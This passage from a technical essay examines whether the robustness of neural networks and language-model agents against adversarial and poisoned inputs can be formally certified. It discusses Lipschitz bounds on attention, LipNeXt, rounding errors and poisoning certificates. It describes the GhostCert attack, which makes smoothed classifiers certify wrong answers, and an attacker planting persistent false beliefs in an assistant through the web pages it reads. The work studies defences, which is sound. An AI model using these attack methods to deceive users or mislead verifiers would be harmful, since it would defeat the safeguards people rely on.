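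The Euclidean radius itself need not shrink as d grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that it does, citing an upper limit that contains the factor 1/√d. But the limit also contains a factor for the length of the noise, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ typically has length σ√d. For a fixed σ, the √d and 1/√d cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ.

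Reducing the number of dimensions before adding noise can help. If a program first averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels, only a sixteenth as many numbers remain, and the same R covers a per-pixel change four times as large, but the classifier loses fine detail. For a language model, the dimension also grows with the length of the conversation. If each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, a thousand tokens contain about four million, and the allowed change per number falls to R/2,024.

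### Attention and the missing Lipschitz constant

The stability theorems for recurrent networks require ρ < 1. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that the attention in standard Transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A small example shows why. Let each token be a single number, and let attention replace a token x by a weighted average of all the tokens, where each token z has weight proportional to exp(xz). Take three tokens with the values 0, 10 and −10. For the first token, all weights are equal, so its output is 0. If an attacker changes it from 0 to 0.1, the weight on 10 becomes about seven times the weight on −10, and the output jumps to 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the input. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the same change moves the output to almost 100, a factor of almost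 1,000, and this factor grows without limit as the other tokens get larger.

Real Transformers don't receive arbitrarily large inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction to bounded inputs hardly matters in practice, since a model's set of possible inputs is finite. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, note that Transformers normalise each token before attention, which limits its size. They proved that for tokens of limited size, the Lipschitz constant grows no faster than C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the weights and the size limit. Their other bound, for very long sequences, doesn't depend on n but grows exponentially with the square of the size limit.

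Castin and colleagues also measured sensitivity in two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. It grew with text length n, roughly as n^(1/4) on real text and as √n on inputs built to maximise it. At those rates, making a text 100 times longer would increase sensitivity about threefold in ordinary use and tenfold under attack. The latter inputs were lists of numbers fed directly to the attention layer, so an attacker who can only type text might not be able to produce them. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still describes attention as having local bounds but no global one.

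A finite Lipschitz constant is not enough to prove contraction, which requires a constant below 1. A Transformer layer usually adds its result to its input, x + f(x), so if f has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, the bound for the layer is 1.5. For 50 such layers, the bound is 1.5^50, or about 600 million. The true sensitivity may be much lower, but this bound does not prove that old differences fade.

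Retained text is another obstacle in conversations. If the model's state includes an old hostile message, no update can make the attacked and clean states converge, though the message's effect on the model's answers can fade.

Designers can change attention to make it easier to bound. Kim and colleagues applied the same learned transformation to each pair of tokens, then compared them by squared distance instead of by dot product. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant however large the input values are, although its bound for Euclidean distance still grows slightly faster than √n, where n is the number of tokens.

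*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how much accuracy a model can lose when the whole network has a low Lipschitz bound. A small Transformer with a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the next characters or word pieces in Shakespeare's plays. On internet text, a Transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21%. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required raising the bound to 10^264. The certified radius is the model's lead for its answer divided by the bound, so a bound this large makes the radius effectively zero.

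### The largest certified networks

Image classifiers without attention have got much further. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Their layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect lists of numbers without changing the distances between them, so multiplying the layers' constants no longer makes the bound loose. The networks combine information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of their numbers sideways or up and down, which also preserves distances.

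The table gives its best results. The permitted change is measured as Euclidean distance over the whole image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no permitted change alters the answer.

| Images | Parameters | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
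| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The last two rows come from separately trained networks. The best earlier networks of this kind had fewer than 90 million parameters and reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 40.7% for the smaller change and 14.2% for the larger. Certified accuracy was still rising with size, but slowly. Doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised it from 21.1% to 22.4% for the larger change.

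These guarantees cover only very small changes. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a distance of 0.14 changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness level. On CIFAR-10, changing each value by eight levels can reach a total distance of 1.74, four times the largest change in the table. The guarantees also come with a large loss of accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet images, even the best LipNeXt result is about 21 points below the average of the ten most robust models in Bunzel's comparison.

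Smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and Hu and colleagues note that most studies have therefore tested it on at most 1,000 images. A chatbot that used 10,000 noisy copies for each token would need five million runs for a 500-token reply. LipNeXt needs only one run, but it only classifies single images. Although it has two billion parameters, it doesn't make a language model of the same size easier to certify, because it has no attention or memory and doesn't handle conversations.

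### Proofs about exact numbers

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Large networks often use bfloat16, a compact format in which 256 and 258 are neighbouring values. Suppose a network calculates

s = (x + 256) − 256

and answers "yes" if s is above zero. For any x between 0.5 and 0.9, exact arithmetic gives s = x, so a verifier would certify that the answer is always "yes". In bfloat16, x + 256 rounds to 256, s is zero, and the network always answers "no". The proof is correct, but it describes a different calculation from the one the computer performs.

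Rounding can also change an image by more than the permitted amount. Storing a bright 224 by 224 pixel colour image in bfloat16 can move it by a distance of about 0.44, three times the smaller limit for ImageNet. Two images within the limit of each other may be further apart than the limit after rounding.

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16 and used a shortened formula to update its matrices. The formula introduces small errors that stop the matrices from being exactly orthogonal, so the training program makes them orthogonal again once per pass through the data. If each of 32 layers still stretched distances by 0.1% too much, the network's Lipschitz constant would be 1.03 instead of 1, and the correct certified radius would be about 3% smaller. An older method in their comparison sometimes produced numbers too large for bfloat16, so they had to train it in a more precise format.

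These rounding problems are fairly simple to fix in principle. A verifier can widen every interval by the largest possible rounding error and certify the network only if the answer still can't change. But the extra width builds up through the layers, and the proof has to match the number format and order of operations used when the network runs, because the same sum can round differently on a processor that adds the numbers in another order.

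### Why proofs about learning stop at simple models

A defender who uses the certificate that Bose and colleagues derived against adaptive poisoning must find the largest value of an expression over all possible weights and all allowed poisoned points. When a model estimates an average, the expression is a quadratic, and a standard program can find its maximum. For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues had to split the problem into two cases and replace some terms with simpler upper bounds. They also explain how to extend this to more than two classes.

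For a deep network, the expression has a dimension for each of millions or billions of weights, and it can have many peaks. Checking a large sample of weights isn't enough, because a single higher peak elsewhere would invalidate the limit. Bose and colleagues suggest that AI systems might help find good certificates, since one has already learned to find similar functions for other dynamical systems. Someone would still have to prove that the function works for all weights. The barrier certificates of Taheri and colleagues cover deep networks, but only with a statistical guarantee based on simulated attacks.

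Regularisation can keep a deep network's weights inside an invariant ball, as it does for a linear classifier, but the developer also has to clip every update to a maximum length. This is because how far an update moves one layer also depends on the weights of the other layers. The ball contains harmful networks as well as good ones, and nobody knows how to calculate a useful limit on how harmful a network inside it can be.

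### A constant answer can still be false

A robustness certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same for all inputs near the one the model received. If an attacker has already changed that input, the certified answer may be wrong.

In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) showed how to make image classifiers that use randomised smoothing certify wrong answers. Their attack, GhostCert, changes the answer on many noisy copies of an image at once, whereas an ordinary attack needs to change only one answer. The smoothed classifier then outputs the wrong class with a large certified radius. GhostCert alters only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier, and follows the outlines of objects to make the changes harder to see.

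In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. After a change of distance 4, the classifier gave it the wrong class with a certified radius of 1.23. Both certificates are valid because the change is much larger than either radius. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a distance of 4 would change each colour value by between two and three brightness levels, although GhostCert concentrates the change in smaller regions.

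Vo and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified ImageNet images in each setting, with full access to the model. Against a group of three smoothed networks with light noise, nearly all attacks produced a certificate for a wrong class, and over 80% produced one for the attacker's chosen class. DensePure, a stronger defence that removes noise before classifying, failed in 30% to 100% of cases, depending on the noise and the size of the change. Attacks too weak to produce a false certificate sometimes made the classifier decline to answer. This happened in 84% of attempts with one combination of noise and size of change.

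People chose GhostCert's images as more natural than an older attack's in between 58% and 74% of their choices. The older attack needed changes of about 13 in the published examples. The comparison doesn't show whether people would notice GhostCert's changes when looking at an image next to its original.

This result matters for lasting beliefs because an attacker may plant a false belief that has a large certified radius, and the certificate then also guarantees that small honest corrections will fail. Vo and colleagues advise caution in treating a certificate as a sign that an answer is correct. A defender could calculate the radius from an input known to be clean, such as a document with a verified origin, but most web pages have no such reference.

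### When answers change the next input

Many proofs compare two fixed sequences of inputs that differ by at most ε at each step, but an agent's inputs also depend on its earlier actions. An assistant that has come to favour one cloud provider may search for that provider's name and read more praise on its marketing pages. The attacker didn't write those pages, so ε doesn't include their effect.

The error recursion can include this feedback. Let g be the largest factor by which the world turns a difference in belief into a difference in the next input. The two inputs then differ by at most ε + g·d(t), which gives

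d(t+1) ≤ (ρ + Lg)d(t) + Lε

The shift stays bounded in the long run only if ρ + Lg is below 1. The table uses ρ = 0.9, L = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, with the attacker active at every step.

| Feedback g | ρ + Lg | Largest possible shift after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 11.6 |

The model is the same in all four rows. A developer who tested it on recorded inputs would correctly conclude that it forgets, but shifts can still grow if the feedback is strong enough. A defender can calculate g for a car whose response to steering is well understood, but nobody has a reliable upper limit on g for the open web. Policy smoothing avoids this problem by certifying whole episodes in which the environment reacts to the agent, but only against an attacker with a limited total budget.

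*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single guard can certify an agent, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In its example, a language model plans a care robot's visits to three rooms. Software can check the plan against the rules in advance, but it can't find out that one room is closed for a medical procedure until the robot observes the building, and it can check speed and distance only while the robot is moving. This is a strong argument against relying on a filter that reads only the plan, but it doesn't establish that three guards are enough.

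### Guarantees for parts of a system

Supporters of proofs reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. Bensalem and colleagues propose giving each of their three layers a contract under which the layer's guarantee holds with at least a stated probability if its assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If each of the three guarantees fails at most 1% of the time, all three hold at least 97% of the time, even if the failures are related.

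That bound weakens quickly over a long task. If each step can fail 3% of the time and nothing more is known, the guarantee for the whole task disappears after 34 steps. For a 95% guarantee over 100 steps, each step could fail at most 0.05% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues list three open problems that make such low rates hard to establish: the steps of an agent's run aren't independent samples, conditions change after testing, and several agents may affect one another.

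Proofs work best for components with simple rules, such as a payment gate like Louck's, a recurrent network that tracks a physical system, or a program that counts votes. These guarantees reduce harm, but none of them covers the language model that advises the finance chief.

### The missing theorem

A theorem that settled the question for such a model would need two parts. The first would limit belief shifts. Suppose an adaptive attacker controls at most k of the sources that a large language model reads over N steps, and may write anything in them. With probability at least 1 − α,

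d(t) ≤ δ at every step t from 1 to N

where δ is small enough to prevent harmful actions. The second part would guarantee that the model still learns: if enough honest sources report a change in the facts, its belief must move by at least a stated amount. Without the second part, a model that ignores everything would qualify.

No existing certificate comes close to covering both parts. Policy smoothing allows for memory, an adaptive attacker and an environment that reacts, but its attacker can make only small numeric changes. The certificate of Bose and colleagues holds for any number of steps, but its learner is linear. Voting over separately read pages allows arbitrary text and works with any language model, as long as the attacker can't influence which pages the assistant reads. It works because the model carries nothing over from one page to the next, whereas the theorem would have to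 cover a model that carries its beliefs forward.
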